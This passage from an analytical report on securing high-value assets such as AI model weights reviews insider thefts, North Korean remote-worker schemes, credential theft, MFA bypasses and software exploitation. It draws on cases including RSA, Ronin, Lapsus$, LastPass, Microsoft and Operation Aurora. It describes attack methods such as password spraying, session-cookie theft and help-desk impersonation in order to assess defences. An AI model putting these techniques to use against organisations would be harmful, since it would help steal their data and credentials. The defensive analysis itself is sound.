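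Li was one of xAI's first twenty or so engineers. He helped train its model, Grok, and had access across the company's technology. xAI alleges that he renamed and compressed the files before uploading them, then deleted his browser history and system logs. It also says that he admitted taking the files and concealing it, in a handwritten document and in meetings where his lawyer was present. Those admissions would be strong evidence, but xAI's account is the only public source for them.

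The courts' decisions are much narrower. In September 2025 Judge Rita Lin issued a temporary restraining order, a short-term order that a court can give before hearing all the evidence. Li's lawyer had conceded that an order would come, but worried that parts of it could force Li to incriminate himself in a criminal investigation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). The order included a finding that xAI was likely to win on its trade-secret claim, according to the law firm Beck Reed Riden's commentary, *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*. That finding is a prediction about a trial, and a judge can make it while the defendant has good reasons to stay silent.

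xAI also sued OpenAI, and that case has gone badly. Lin dismissed it in February 2026 and dismissed an amended version later in the year. In her view xAI had tried to present "routine" parts of hiring, such as asking about past projects, as attempts to induce theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*. xAI also failed to show that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed anything, Reuters' *US judge dismisses Elon Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* reported. These dismissals clear OpenAI of the claims as xAI wrote them. They leave open whether Li took the files.

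If xAI is right about Li, its exit paperwork failed in the same way as Google's. xAI requires departing staff to certify that they have searched for and returned all company documents, and Li signed the certificate on his last day, a week after the alleged copying. Ding and You signed comparable statements, and both were false. Such forms make a later lawsuit easier to win, but to prevent the theft, an employer has to check the logs before the person leaves.

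### North Korean remote workers

Planting an employee used to take years of preparation and a plausible life story. Remote work has made it easy enough for North Korea to do on a large scale. A technical worker, often living in China or Russia, applies for a remote job under a stolen or borrowed American identity. The employer posts a laptop to an address in the United States, where a paid accomplice plugs it in alongside dozens of others. The accomplice installs software that lets the worker control the laptop from abroad, so to the employer the worker appears to be an American logging in from an American home.

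Christina Chapman ran one of these "laptop farms" in Arizona. The Justice Department said she helped workers use 68 stolen identities to get jobs at 309 American companies, bringing in more than $17 million. A judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025. A few weeks earlier, the department had announced searches of 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states.

Most of these workers seem to want the salary, which goes largely to the North Korean government. Many do the work they were hired for, at least for a while, but their access could later be used for theft. The FBI warned in January 2025 that such workers had copied companies' code repositories to personal accounts and that some had held the code for ransom. In one case, prosecutors said, workers inside two cryptocurrency businesses took more than $900,000, partly by altering the source code that controlled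 the funds. In another case, a worker opened restricted military data at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

Ordinary hiring checks are weak against this because the identity belongs to a real person with a clean record. KnowBe4, an American security training company, reported in July 2024 that it had hired one of these workers after four video interviews and a background check. The applicant's photograph was a stock image altered with AI. The worker began loading malware as soon as the laptop arrived, and the company's security team cut off the machine within about 25 minutes. A worker who just does the job gives a security team much less to notice, so Mandiant's median of 122 days before detection is probably more typical.

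Meeting a new hire in person once, or requiring them to collect their laptop at an office, would defeat most of these schemes. The schemes are much less likely to place someone among the few people who handle a frontier model's weights, because those people tend to be known in their field and to work on site. A job as a junior remote programmer at a supplier is a more realistic target, and could still give attackers source code or a first foothold for a larger operation.

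### What the public counts cover

The CSIS list contains 224 reported instances of Chinese espionage against the United States since 2000. The shares below cover only the cases in which CSIS could identify the actor and intent.

| | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Actor: Chinese military or government employees | 49% |
| Actor: private Chinese citizens | 41% |
| Actor: others, mostly Americans recruited by Chinese officials | 10% |
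| Method: hacking | 46% |
| Target: commercial technology | 54% |
| Target: military technology | 29% |
| Target: civilian agencies or politicians | 17% |

The other 54 percent of methods also includes influence operations and attempts to buy military equipment, so the insiders' share is smaller than that. The hacking figure is uncertain too. CSIS mentions 104 hacking cases in the most recent ten years, which is 46 percent of 224. If that is where the percentage comes from, it omits many older hacks that are on the list.

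The CSIS list leaves out spying on other countries, spying on American companies inside China, most smuggling cases and more than 1,200 intellectual-property lawsuits by American companies against Chinese ones. CSIS calls the list incomplete and "more anecdotal than we would like". Some entries look like duplicates. For example, the same theft of Space Shuttle data from NASA appears under both April 2005 and April 2006. Each entry counts once, whether it covers a technical director who downloaded a paint company's formulas or a Chinese military unit that hacked 115 American victims.

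ITIF's study is based on individual prosecutions, so it has much better detail on how people stole things. However, its ratio of outside attacks to insider cases has no statistical meaning.

The largest count comes from lawsuits. Companies and individuals filed more than 1,500 trade-secret suits in US federal courts in 2025, a record, according to the legal data company LexisNexis. It links the growth partly to people changing jobs more often and to the 2016 law that opened federal courts to these claims. The total does not separate defendants who were employees from those who were business partners or strangers, and a filing is only an accusation. The total shows that disputes over taken information are common, but not that insiders outnumber hackers.

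### Are insiders the most damaging?

Security specialists often describe insiders as rare but unusually harmful, and the cases above partly support this. Insiders know which files matter, so they can take them without the months of searching an outsider may need. Schulte, acting alone, took much of the CIA's collection of hacking tools, and AMSC lost most of its market value after one engineer leaked its source code.

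As noted earlier, court records are biased, and insiders may appear in them so often simply because victims can name them. Google knew Ding's address and login history, and the FBI searched his home eight days after the tip. The five Chinese military hackers whom American prosecutors indicted in 2014, by contrast, were in China and out of reach.

If an insider theft is *k* times as likely as a hack to become public, the true ratio of insider thefts to hacks is the public ratio divided by *k*. The CSIS figures give a public ratio of at most 54 to 46, counting every case without hacking as an insider case. With that ratio, insiders carried out 28 percent of the thefts if *k* is 3, and 70 percent if *k* is one half, as it might be if patient recruits like Chung are harder to find than malicious software. Nobody has measured *k*, and it probably differs between a departing engineer and a professional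 spy.

Large hacks also weaken the claim, because one operation can target many companies, while an insider can usually steal from only one employer at a time. In Operation Aurora, which Google disclosed in 2010, intruders took parts of Google's source code and targeted several dozen other corporations, according to ITIF. Some thefts may involve both hackers and insiders, however. Google reportedly also investigated whether people in its China office had helped with Aurora. If anyone had, a theft recorded as a hack would have been partly the work of an insider.

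The evidence suggests that a single insider can do as much harm to one organisation as a large hacking operation, and that as an organisation gets better at keeping outsiders away, a larger share of its remaining risk comes from its own people. There is no good evidence that insiders cause the most damage overall.

For the owner of one valuable file, the number of people with access matters more than any national ranking. If each of *n* people independently has a probability *q* of stealing the file in a given year, the chance that at least one of them steals it is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. If *q* is one in a thousand, an illustrative figure, the chance is about 5 percent for 50 people and 63 percent for 1,000. This supports limiting access to the "low tens" of people, as some of RAND's experts wanted. Besides the people on the access list, the count has to include administrators who could give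 themselves access, as Schulte did.

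## Deceiving staff and reusing stolen logins

An outsider can get an employee's access by taking over their account, without recruiting them. Each person on an access list therefore adds two risks: they might steal the asset themselves, or, even if they are honest, someone else might steal their login.

Deception and stolen logins are hard to separate because deceiving staff usually yields a login. An intruder who tricks an employee into revealing a password then logs in as that employee, and the intruder's activity looks like normal work. Months later, an investigator may find only a valid login and no trace of how the intruder got the password.

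### How attackers get a login

A phishing email either carries malicious software or links to a fake login page. A simple fake page records the password. A more elaborate one relays everything between the employee and the real site and keeps a copy for the attacker, so the employee logs in successfully and notices nothing.

In voice phishing, the attacker talks to the target live instead of sending a message. The caller may pose as IT support and ask an employee to approve a login, or pose as the employee and ask the help desk to reset a password. Some help desks check identity with questions whose answers an outsider can look up. Attackers collected such answers in advance, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023), an official American inquiry into a wave of thefts from large companies.

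A false job offer gives the attacker an excuse to talk to the target for weeks and to send documents that the target wants to open. The target may also not want to tell their employer's security team about the conversation.

Attackers can guess passwords without deceiving anyone. Trying thousands of passwords on one account would lock it, so they try a few common passwords on many accounts, a technique called password spraying. If one account in 200 has a password on the attacker's list, the chance of getting into at least one of 1,000 accounts is 1 − 0.995^1000, or more than 99 percent.

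Infostealers are malware that copies the passwords and other credentials saved on a computer, which its operators then sell. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that a low-skilled attacker could spend a few thousand dollars to start an attack that worked even against well-defended organisations. That sum is within the $10,000 budget of RAND's second-lowest attacker tier. The Board also cites a count by the security firm Recorded Future, in which the number of credentials on sale rose 600 percent in a year.

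Some thieves get into accounts without a password. After a user logs in, the website gives the browser a session cookie so that the user does not have to log in again for every page. Anyone with a copy of the cookie may be able to continue the session. Programs that connect to one another use similar credentials called tokens, some of which stay valid for months. An attacker can steal a token, or persuade an employee to authorise a malicious application, which then receives its own token.

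### What the common defences stop

Multifactor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity besides the password. The most familiar kind is a one-time code, sent by text message or shown in an app or on a small device. An attacker who has only the password can't log in, but one who gets the employee to enter the code on a fake page can, because the page relays it to the real site within seconds.

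An attacker can also receive a victim's text-message codes by getting a phone company to move the victim's number to another SIM card. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard of shop employees who did this for as little as $500 to $1,000. Some companies instead ask employees to approve a login prompt on their phones. Attackers responded by sending repeated prompts, sometimes late at night, until the employee approved one. Requiring the employee to enter a number shown on the login screen made this harder.

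Phishing-resistant hardware keys, which usually follow a standard called FIDO2, work differently:

1. When the employee registers the key with a site, the key creates a pair of linked numbers. It keeps the private one and gives the site the public one.
2. At each login, the site sends a fresh random challenge, and the key signs it with the private number.
3. The key uses that private number only for the web address where the employee registered it. A fake page has a different address, so it gets nothing that the real site would accept.

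The employee has no code to type into the wrong page or read out over the phone.

A device check lets people log in only from machines the company manages. Short token lifetimes limit how long an attacker can use a stolen session.

| Attack | One-time codes | Hardware keys | Device checks | Short token lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake login page | Stop simple pages, not relays | Stop it | Usually stop it | Limit a captured session |
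| Malicious attachment, including in a false job offer | No | No | Only if the target opens it on a personal machine | Little effect |
| Help-desk reset | No, if the caller can register a new phone | No, if the caller can register a new key | Stop it, unless the help desk also approves the caller's machine | No |
| Password guessing | Stop it | Stop it | Stop it | No |
| Infostealer: saved passwords | Mostly stop reuse | Stop reuse | Stop reuse from another machine | No |
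| Stolen session cookie or token | No | No | Stop it if the service checks the device throughout the session | Limit it |

All of this assumes that the defence covers the account in question and has no exemptions.

A thief who copies a session cookie at a random moment can use it, on average, for half its lifetime, which is 15 days for a 30-day session and four hours for an 8-hour one. Four hours is enough to copy a 2-terabyte weight file at 10 gigabits per second, which takes 27 minutes, but not at 100 megabits per second, which takes 44 hours. Short lifetimes therefore work much better alongside a cap on outgoing data. They do little if malware stays on the employee's machine, since it can copy each new cookie as it arrives.

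### RSA, 2011

The American security company RSA makes SecurID, a system that includes small devices that display one-time codes. On 14 March 2011, Adobe acknowledged that attackers were exploiting a new flaw in its Flash software, and three days later RSA disclosed the theft of secret files about SecurID (Krebs on Security, 2011).

RSA executive Uri Rivner gave the company's account of the breach. Attackers sent two different emails over two days to two small groups of employees who were not obvious targets, according to iTnews' *Phishing and Flash flaw bagged RSA*. Rivner later told a conference covered by eWeek that only four people received the emails. The spam filter sent the message to the junk folder, but one employee retrieved it and opened the attached spreadsheet, titled "2011 Recruitment Plan" (Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA hackers exploited Adobe Flash vulnerability* describes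 the file).

The spreadsheet exploited the Flash flaw, a zero-day that Adobe had not yet fixed, to install a program that let the attackers control the computer. The infected computer connected to the attackers, which is harder to detect than the attackers connecting to it, Rivner said in ITPro's *RSA hackers exploit Adobe flaw*. The attackers then gained higher privileges and reached the SecurID files. They copied the files in password-protected archives to a compromised server outside RSA, collected them and deleted the copies, according to Virus Bulletin's *RSA gives insight into anatomy of attack on its systems* (2011).

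RSA said that the stolen information could weaken SecurID but was not enough for a direct attack on customers. Rivner stressed that RSA had detected the attack quickly, though not soon enough to prevent the theft of the files.

A dataset could classify this theft as phishing or as the exploitation of a software flaw, since the attackers needed both. MFA would not have kept them out, because the employee never gave away a login. The theft also exposed a weakness of one-time codes. A SecurID device calculates its codes from a secret number that the login server must also store, so there is a second copy to steal. A site that uses FIDO2 keys stores only public numbers, which a thief cannot use to log in.

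### The Ronin bridge, 2022

Ronin is a blockchain built by Sky Mavis, the company behind the game Axie Infinity. Its "bridge" held cryptocurrency that users had moved to Ronin from other blockchains. A withdrawal needed signatures from five of the nine validators, which were computers that each held a private key. Sky Mavis ran four of the nine, so in theory nobody could empty the bridge by breaking into Sky Mavis alone.

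According to Ronin's own post-mortem, *Back to Building*, Sky Mavis employees were facing constant phishing on social channels, and the attacker compromised one employee. The attacker then used that employee's access to work through the company's systems to its four validators. Press reports described the lure as a fake job offer, which the post-mortem does not mention.

The fifth signature came from the Axie DAO, a separate organisation linked to the game. In November 2021 it had let Sky Mavis sign transactions on its behalf to cope with heavy traffic. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. On 23 March 2022 the attacker used it to add the fifth signature and withdrew 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC (a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar), together worth roughly $600 million. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea's Lazarus Group.

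No one noticed the theft for six days, although the transfers were on a public ledger. According to Fortune (2022), it was discovered after a user could not withdraw funds. Sky Mavis had no proper system for tracking large outflows.

Requiring several keys protects an asset only if a thief has to steal them separately. Suppose a thief has a 5 percent chance of getting any given key in a year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of getting at least five of nine keys is about one in 30,000. If one intrusion yields all five, the chance is one in 20. Sky Mavis responded by requiring eight signatures and adding validators, which helps to the extent that other organisations run the new validators on separate systems. A rule that two employees must approve access to model weights has the same weakness if one administrator's account can approve for both.

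### Lapsus$, 2021 to 2022

Lapsus$ was a loose group with eight to ten known members, mostly in Britain and Brazil, some of them teenagers. From late 2021 it stole source code from some of the world's best-resourced companies and then tried to extort money from them. The Cyber Safety Review Board studied Lapsus$ together with similar groups because investigators could not always tell which group was behind an attack.

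These groups got in by nearly every method described above. They bought stolen logins, called help desks, hijacked phone numbers and wore employees down with repeated login prompts. Lapsus$ also advertised for insiders, offering phone company employees as much as $20,000 a week. Some of the groups exploited known software flaws, but researchers did not see them use any zero-days.

Once inside, the intruders often found more credentials easily. The Board's examples are administrator passwords in a spreadsheet, cloud access keys in the workplace chat program Slack, and instructions for reaching the source code on a shared drive. The intruders also exploited unpatched flaws to gain more powerful accounts. One security company estimated that 40 to 60 percent of Lapsus$ intrusions involved exploiting Active Directory, the Microsoft software that many companies use to manage accounts.

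Some large companies evidently could not stop attackers from taking hundreds of gigabytes of their most valuable data. One technology company lost about 37 gigabytes of source code covering more than 250 projects, another lost 190 gigabytes, and a third lost 750 gigabytes of code and development tools, which is nearly half the size of Kimi K3's weight file.

The Board's list mixes confirmed losses with press reports and attackers' claims, and some entries are doubtful. According to one, attackers took more than 10 petabytes from a phone company. Copying that much would take about 93 days at 10 gigabits per second, so the figure is more likely the amount they could access than the amount they took.

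The review describes only in general terms how long detection took. In most of the disruptive attacks, the damage came before the victim knew of the intrusion. At least one theft ended early because the attackers boasted in public while they were still copying data, which a spy would not have done, and the company cut them off.

### LastPass, 2022

LastPass stores customers' passwords in encrypted vaults. In August 2022 an intruder compromised a software engineer's work laptop and used it to enter the company's development environment. The intruder copied 14 of about 200 source-code repositories, along with technical documents and some internal credentials, according to *Security Incident Update and Recommended Actions* by the company's chief executive (Toubba, 2023). LastPass rebuilt the environment, replaced the credentials it knew were exposed and declared the incident closed.

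CyberInsider reports that some of the stolen credentials were encrypted and that senior employees kept the decryption keys in their own vaults. Only four engineers had the keys to the cloud storage that held the customer backups. The intruder exploited a known flaw in a media program on one of these engineers' personal home computers to install a keylogger, which records typing. According to a LastPass statement quoted by Computer Weekly, the keylogger captured the master password after the engineer had passed the MFA check.

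ITPro's *LastPass hit with ICO fine after 2022 data breach* reports, citing the British data-protection regulator (ICO), that the intruder bypassed MFA with a cookie that marked the computer as a trusted device, and that a single master password opened both the engineer's personal and business vaults. The business vault contained the cloud access key and the decryption key that the intruder needed.

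The stolen data included backups of all customer vaults and an encrypted database of MFA secrets, whose key the intruder had also stolen. The ICO fined LastPass £1,228,283 (*Penalty Notice*, 2025). It found no evidence that the intruder could decrypt customers' stored passwords, because LastPass never held their master passwords. Strong master passwords should protect the vaults, but a thief with a copy can keep guessing weak ones indefinitely, and LastPass cannot stop the guessing by locking the account.

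The first intrusion was in August, the last activity that LastPass detected was on 26 October, and LastPass first reported the breach to the regulator on 30 November. Three to four months passed between the first intrusion and that report, even though the company had found and investigated the first part of the theft. Closing the first case did not stop the intruder, who was already using what they had stolen. According to a LastPass statement in SecurityWeek, the second stage began before staff had finished resetting the stolen credentials.

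Four people with access is well below the "low tens" that some of RAND's experts wanted for model weights. With a short access list, fewer people can leak or lose the asset, but an attacker can also concentrate on a few targets, whose home computers can matter as much as their work laptops.

### Midnight Blizzard at Microsoft, 2023 to 2024

Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the American and British governments identify as Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. Microsoft (2024) reported that in late November 2023 the group guessed the password of one of the company's old test accounts, which did not have MFA. The group made few guesses and sent them through home internet connections in many places so that they would not stand out.

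The account gave the group control of an old test application that still had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate systems. The group created more applications and used the old one to give them access to every corporate mailbox. It then read the email of senior executives and of security and legal staff, apparently looking at first for what Microsoft knew about the group.

Microsoft detected the attack on 12 January 2024, six or seven weeks after it began. A week later, Microsoft announced that it had no evidence that the group had accessed source code. By March, according to Microsoft, the group was using passwords and other secrets found in the stolen emails, and had accessed some source-code repositories and internal systems. The group had also increased its password spraying in February by as much as tenfold.

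Microsoft discovered the intrusion while it was still mostly an email theft, but the group later reached source code anyway. The stolen emails contained secrets, some of them shared between Microsoft and its customers, and each remained useful until someone found and replaced it. LastPass had similarly failed to replace stolen credentials before an intruder used them. After an intrusion, a company has to replace every credential the intruder could have read, ideally before the intruder has sorted through them.

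Microsoft sells its own MFA, but its rules had missed the test account, and the group needed only that one account. Microsoft says its current rules would have required MFA on it.

### From email to live conversation

By 2025, Mandiant was tracing more intrusions to voice phishing (11 percent) than to email phishing (6 percent). Voice phishing accounted for 23 percent of intrusions into cloud systems, according to Expert Insights' *Attackers Are Calling, Not Clicking* (2026).

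Kutscher attributes the decline of email phishing to better automated controls. A company can scan every incoming email for malicious links and attachments, but a phone call does not go through that filter. The caller can also hear hesitation and change the story.

Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* describes two campaigns from 2025. In one, callers persuaded employees to hand over credentials and authorise altered versions of legitimate business applications. In the other, callers posed as employees and asked help desks to reset passwords and change MFA. Both exploited procedures the companies had set up for their own staff.

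The change is less clear outside Mandiant's caseload. In Verizon's broader data, phishing is still much more common than live deception. Both sets of figures are shares of a total, so email phishing's share can fall without email phishing becoming rarer. Mandiant's targeted cases are still the better guide for an AI developer, because an attacker who wants one particular company's files has reason to spend hours on the phone.

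Language models may make deception by email more like conversation. State-backed and criminal groups already use them to replace mass emails with personal exchanges that build trust, though Mandiant judged overall that AI did not directly cause the breaches of 2025.

### Do hardware keys close the route?

Hardware keys would probably have prevented only some of these thefts. They would not have stopped the entry at RSA, because the employee opened a malicious file, or at Ronin if the lure carried malware. At Microsoft, any form of MFA would have stopped the attacker from logging in with a guessed password, so the problem was that the account lacked MFA, not which type was used. At LastPass, the trusted-device cookie would have bypassed a hardware key as easily as it bypassed the existing check. Restricting the business vault to company machines would have protected it better.

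The Lapsus$ attacks are the strongest evidence for hardware keys. The keys would have defeated the group's hijacked phone numbers, repeated prompts and fake login pages, and the Cyber Safety Review Board found that hardware-backed FIDO2 systems "proved most resilient". The Board based this finding on interviews with victims and experts, and some victims declined to take part. Companies that buy hardware keys probably also have better monitoring and stricter help desks, so the keys may not fully explain the resilience.

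Kutscher writes that live deception frequently gets past "traditional" MFA. This doesn't establish how often it gets past hardware keys, and a company that switches to them should expect fewer successful attacks. But the keys protect only the login itself. An attacker can still persuade the help desk to register a new key, steal the session after login, or control the computer where the employee uses the key.

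Help-desk resets are the easiest of these to fix. After the Lapsus$ attacks, one company began verifying employees by video before resetting their MFA. That is better than security questions, but KnowBe4 hired a North Korean worker after four video interviews, so a video call with someone the help desk has never met is weak evidence of identity. A company can give each person with access to its weights two security keys, so that someone who loses one can still log in, and replace lost keys only in person. This would be expensive for 100,000 employees but is practical for a few dozen.

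Stolen sessions and infected computers are harder to defend against. Tying each session to one machine stops a thief from using a copied cookie elsewhere, but malware on that machine can still act as the employee. For the most sensitive actions, such as exporting weights, a company can require a fresh touch of the security key and approval from a second person on a separate device. A thief would then have to compromise two people at about the same time, unless a forgotten permission lets one account act for both.

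## Exploiting software flaws

Some intruders exploit software flaws, which they can do without an employee's login or an employee's mistake. A software flaw is an error in a program that lets an outsider make it do something its maker never intended, such as run the outsider's commands or skip the password check. Hardware keys don't protect against an attack that skips the login.

### From flaw to theft

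To use a flaw, an attacker first has to reach the program that contains it. An internet-facing server accepts connections from anyone, whereas a browser flaw is useful only if someone opens the attacker's page. The attacker also needs an exploit, which is code or input that triggers the flaw reliably. Many flaws never get one. Even among the flaws disclosed in 2023 with a published exploit or demonstration, Mandiant knew of no attacks using 72 percent, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*.

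A successful exploit gives the attacker control of one machine and whatever that machine can access. The theft then continues much as it would after a stolen login, though attackers may exploit further flaws to take over more powerful accounts. A single break-in can therefore involve several flaws, which is one reason the number of exploited flaws differs from the number of break-ins. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on phones that needed three or more flaws to reach a single objective.

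### Who can afford which flaws

A known flaw is one for which the software's maker has already released a fix, or patch. Attackers look for organisations that have not installed it. The patch reveals roughly where the flaw is, and others sometimes publish working exploits, so even an amateur can attack this way. A zero-day is a flaw that has no patch yet. An attacker has to find or buy it, and may lose the use of it once a victim notices the attack and the maker patches the software.

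Charrier and colleagues at Google counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. The users they could identify were most often commercial surveillance vendors, which sell spying tools, or those vendors' customers. China used at least ten, the most of any state. Financially motivated criminals used nine, and one group, FIN11, or its associates used zero-days in four of the last five years. Zero-days are therefore within reach of RAND's third attacker tier, which includes crime syndicates.

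Attackers who could afford zero-days often do without them. *China's Capabilities for State-Sponsored Cyber Espionage* (Vanderlee, 2022) reports that the Chinese group APT41 used known flaws in products from Citrix, Cisco and Zoho in an early 2020 campaign that affected more than 75 of Mandiant's customers. Charrier and colleagues attributed no zero-days to North Korea in 2025, when it reportedly took 76 percent of the value stolen from cryptocurrency services. This suggests that thieves can steal a great deal without zero-days, although some of North Korea's may have gone unattributed.

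Groups can also share exploits instead of each developing its own. In early 2021, at least five Chinese groups exploited the same zero-days in Microsoft's Exchange email server. Some chose their targets carefully, while others broke into tens of thousands of servers. Vanderlee thinks the groups may have had a common source of exploits, since several used the same code before Microsoft released a patch.

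A zero-day becomes a known flaw once it is disclosed, and attackers often keep using it. Most of the flaws they exploited most often in 2023 were first exploited as zero-days, up from less than half in 2022, according to findings from the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) reported in Schneier on Security's *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (2024). Attackers still had the most success with flaws in the two years after disclosure, when a patch usually exists but many organisations have not installed it.

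### Operation Aurora, 2009 to 2010

In mid-December 2009, Google detected an intrusion into its corporate network. Google disclosed in *A new approach to China* (2010) that the intruders had stolen intellectual property and targeted at least twenty other large companies. CRN's *RSA* put the number above 30 and named Intel and Adobe among the targets. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, later said the operation was attributed to the Chinese government (Walker, 2022).

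The security company McAfee reconstructed the attack. An employee received a link, by email or instant message, that seemed to come from someone they trusted. The link opened a web page hosted in Taiwan, and code on the page exploited a zero-day in Internet Explorer. According to McAfee's *More Details on "Operation Aurora"*, the exploit then installed a program that ran whenever the computer started and contacted a remote server, which let the attackers view and change files. They then used this access to look for source code repositories.

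At Google, the attackers sent the link by instant message and eventually gained control of a repository that the development team used, according to eWeek's *Google Password System Hit in Cyber-attack, Report Says*. The reported target was Gaia, the program that lets people sign in once to use most of Google's services. CBS News' *Cyberattack Targeted Google Password System* says the attack took less than two days. Both articles repeat a New York Times account based on an anonymous source, and Google declined to comment on it.

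Google believed that a primary goal of the attackers was to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. They got into only two accounts, and saw subject lines and account details but not the text of any messages. Code for a sign-in system could help with that goal, so the attackers may have stolen the code partly for that purpose.

Google could not have patched the flaw, because Microsoft had not yet released a fix. Microsoft had received a private report of the flaw, confirmed it in early September, and planned to release a fix in February (Bryant, 2010). It learned of the attacks on 11 January and released the fix on 21 January, so it could move quickly once it had a reason to. The flaw was a zero-day under Charrier and colleagues' definition, which requires only that no patch was public, but not under Vanderlee's, which also requires that the maker was unaware of the flaw.

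A newer browser would probably have helped too. McAfee found that a protection called Data Execution Prevention, which Internet Explorer 8 turned on by default, blocked the only exploit known at the time. A company can therefore make some zero-days useless without knowing they exist.

The attackers may not have needed a second flaw to get the source code. McAfee examined Perforce, the repository software that Google used, and found that it sent passwords unencrypted and let anonymous users create accounts. CRN reports that such bugs gave the attackers easy access to code. Perforce (2010) replied that McAfee had not established that the bugs played any role, and that the attackers had simply posed as legitimate users. Perforce had an interest in saying so, but CIO also reports that the bugs had little to do with the attacks. McAfee's George Kurtz said that most companies had little security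 or logging around their source code. If so, an employee's access would have been enough.

Walker accepts much the same criticism of Google, whose security he describes as "crunchy on the outside, chewy in the middle". Afterwards Google set up Project Zero, a team that makes it harder to break in by looking for undiscovered flaws in Google's own and other companies' software. It also began BeyondCorp, which checks each user's access to each internal service instead of trusting anyone already inside the network. This limits what attackers can reach once they are inside, even if they got in by deceiving an employee.

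### Why attackers favour edge devices

Browsers accounted for less than 10 percent of the zero-days that Charrier and colleagues counted in 2025, far below their share in 2021 and 2022. Browser makers have improved their defences, though attackers may also have become better at hiding. State espionage groups now concentrate on edge devices, the machines that sit between a company's network and the internet, such as routers, firewalls and the VPN gateways that remote employees connect through. Just over half of the zero-days attributed to these groups in 2025 were in edge devices and security appliances.

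An edge device must be reachable from the internet to do its job, so an attacker can target it without persuading anyone to click on anything. It also handles other people's traffic. Kutscher describes intruders using a device's own recording functions to collect unencrypted passwords from that traffic, so they may not need to break into a server or laptop.

Most edge devices can't run the software that companies use to detect suspicious behaviour on laptops and servers. Edge devices also have little storage, so investigators find few traces, and some malware on them survives a restart. Charrier and colleagues counted 14 zero-days in edge devices in 2025, but think the true number is higher because attacks on these devices are hard to detect. This difficulty also helps explain how some espionage implants last for more than a year.

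Patching one flaw may not keep a determined group out. Help Net Security reported that one group exploited two zero-days in the same VPN product within three months. Vanderlee says the intruders who attacked Pulse Secure VPNs between August 2020 and March 2021 cleared logs and clearly knew the devices well. Investigators linked at least 16 malware families to the campaign, all built for those devices.

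Hypervisors, the programs that run many virtual computers on one physical machine, have a similar weakness. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), an attacker who controls the storage underneath can copy a virtual computer's disk without logging in to that computer. If the disk held unencrypted model weights, the virtual computer's own access rules would not protect them.

Mandiant advises companies to send logs from these devices to central storage immediately and to raise an alarm if the logs stop. It also recommends watching the network traffic around machines that can't monitor themselves. A more drastic option is to remove the device. For example, BeyondCorp let Google's employees work without a VPN, although the systems that check their access then become a target.

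### Patching speed and the negative average

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Verizon found that organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of the listed flaws in their systems in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. That median presumably covers only the minority of flaws that were fully fixed, so the typical listed flaw stays open for longer.

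Organisations seem to have fixed about as many of these flaws in 2025 as the year before, but the typical one had 50 percent more to fix. An organisation that had 100 flaws the year before and fixed 38 would have had 150 in 2025 and fixed 39. This calculation is rough because it combines a median with an overall percentage. Even well-run security teams had 60 to 70 percent of listed flaws still open a week after detection, according to Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability exploitation now primary origin of data breaches*.

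Attackers have become faster at exploiting flaws. Mandiant measures "time to exploit", the number of days from the release of a patch to the first known attack. The average fell from 63 days in 2018 to 32 in 2021 and 2022, 5 in 2023 and −1 in 2024. Mandiant estimates −7 for 2025.

The average can be negative because an attack before the patch counts as a negative number of days. If attackers exploit one flaw 40 days before its patch, another 5 days before and a third 24 days after, the average is (−40 − 5 + 24) / 3, or −7 days. Prompt patching could still have prevented the third attack.

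Different changes can produce the same average. In 2023, 97 of the 138 exploited flaws that Mandiant analysed (70 percent) were zero-days, and the average was 5 days. The other figures below are invented to show how the average could fall from 5 days to −7.

| What changes | Share that are zero-days | Zero-days: average days before the patch | Known flaws: average days after the patch | Overall average |
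|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70% | 10 | 40 | 5 |
| Attackers exploit known flaws sooner | 70% | 10 | 0 | −7 |
| Zero-days stay unpatched for longer | 70% | 27 | 40 | −7 |
| More of the flaws are zero-days | 94% | 10 | 40 | −7 |

Faster patching by customers addresses only the first of these changes, because in the other two, no patch is available when the attacks begin.

The average also covers only exploited flaws, so it does not mean that attackers are a week ahead of the typical patch. It may be too high, since victims often don't disclose the date of the first attack. Google Cloud called an earlier set of these figures conservative for that reason. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, reports a median of 5 days for 2025, down from 8.5. This figure is positive because it instead measures the time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on CISA's list.

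Patching quickly is still worthwhile when a flaw starts as a zero-day, because more attackers begin exploiting it later. At least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server before it was patched in July 2025, and three more did afterwards. The three flaws that Mandiant saw exploited most often that year all began as zero-days in internet-facing servers. One was the flaw in Oracle's E-Business Suite, which attackers were using by 9 August 2025, weeks before there was a patch. Until then, a customer's only defences were to keep the server off the open internet or to limit what an intruder could do from it.

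### AI and the discovery of flaws

AI mostly helped attackers with familiar methods in 2025. Verizon found that the median attacker in its data on AI use sought AI help with 15 documented techniques, but less than 2.5 percent of the AI-assisted malware used techniques that were rare in existing malware.

That finding is already dated. According to Computer Weekly, Verizon compiled most of its report before Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model, which shook the whole security industry. Verizon itself noted that in early 2026 AI had become better at finding flaws and turning them into weapons. Google has since identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes was developed with AI, the first such case it has found. The attacker planned to use the exploit on a large scale, and Google thinks it may have prevented this by discovering it first.

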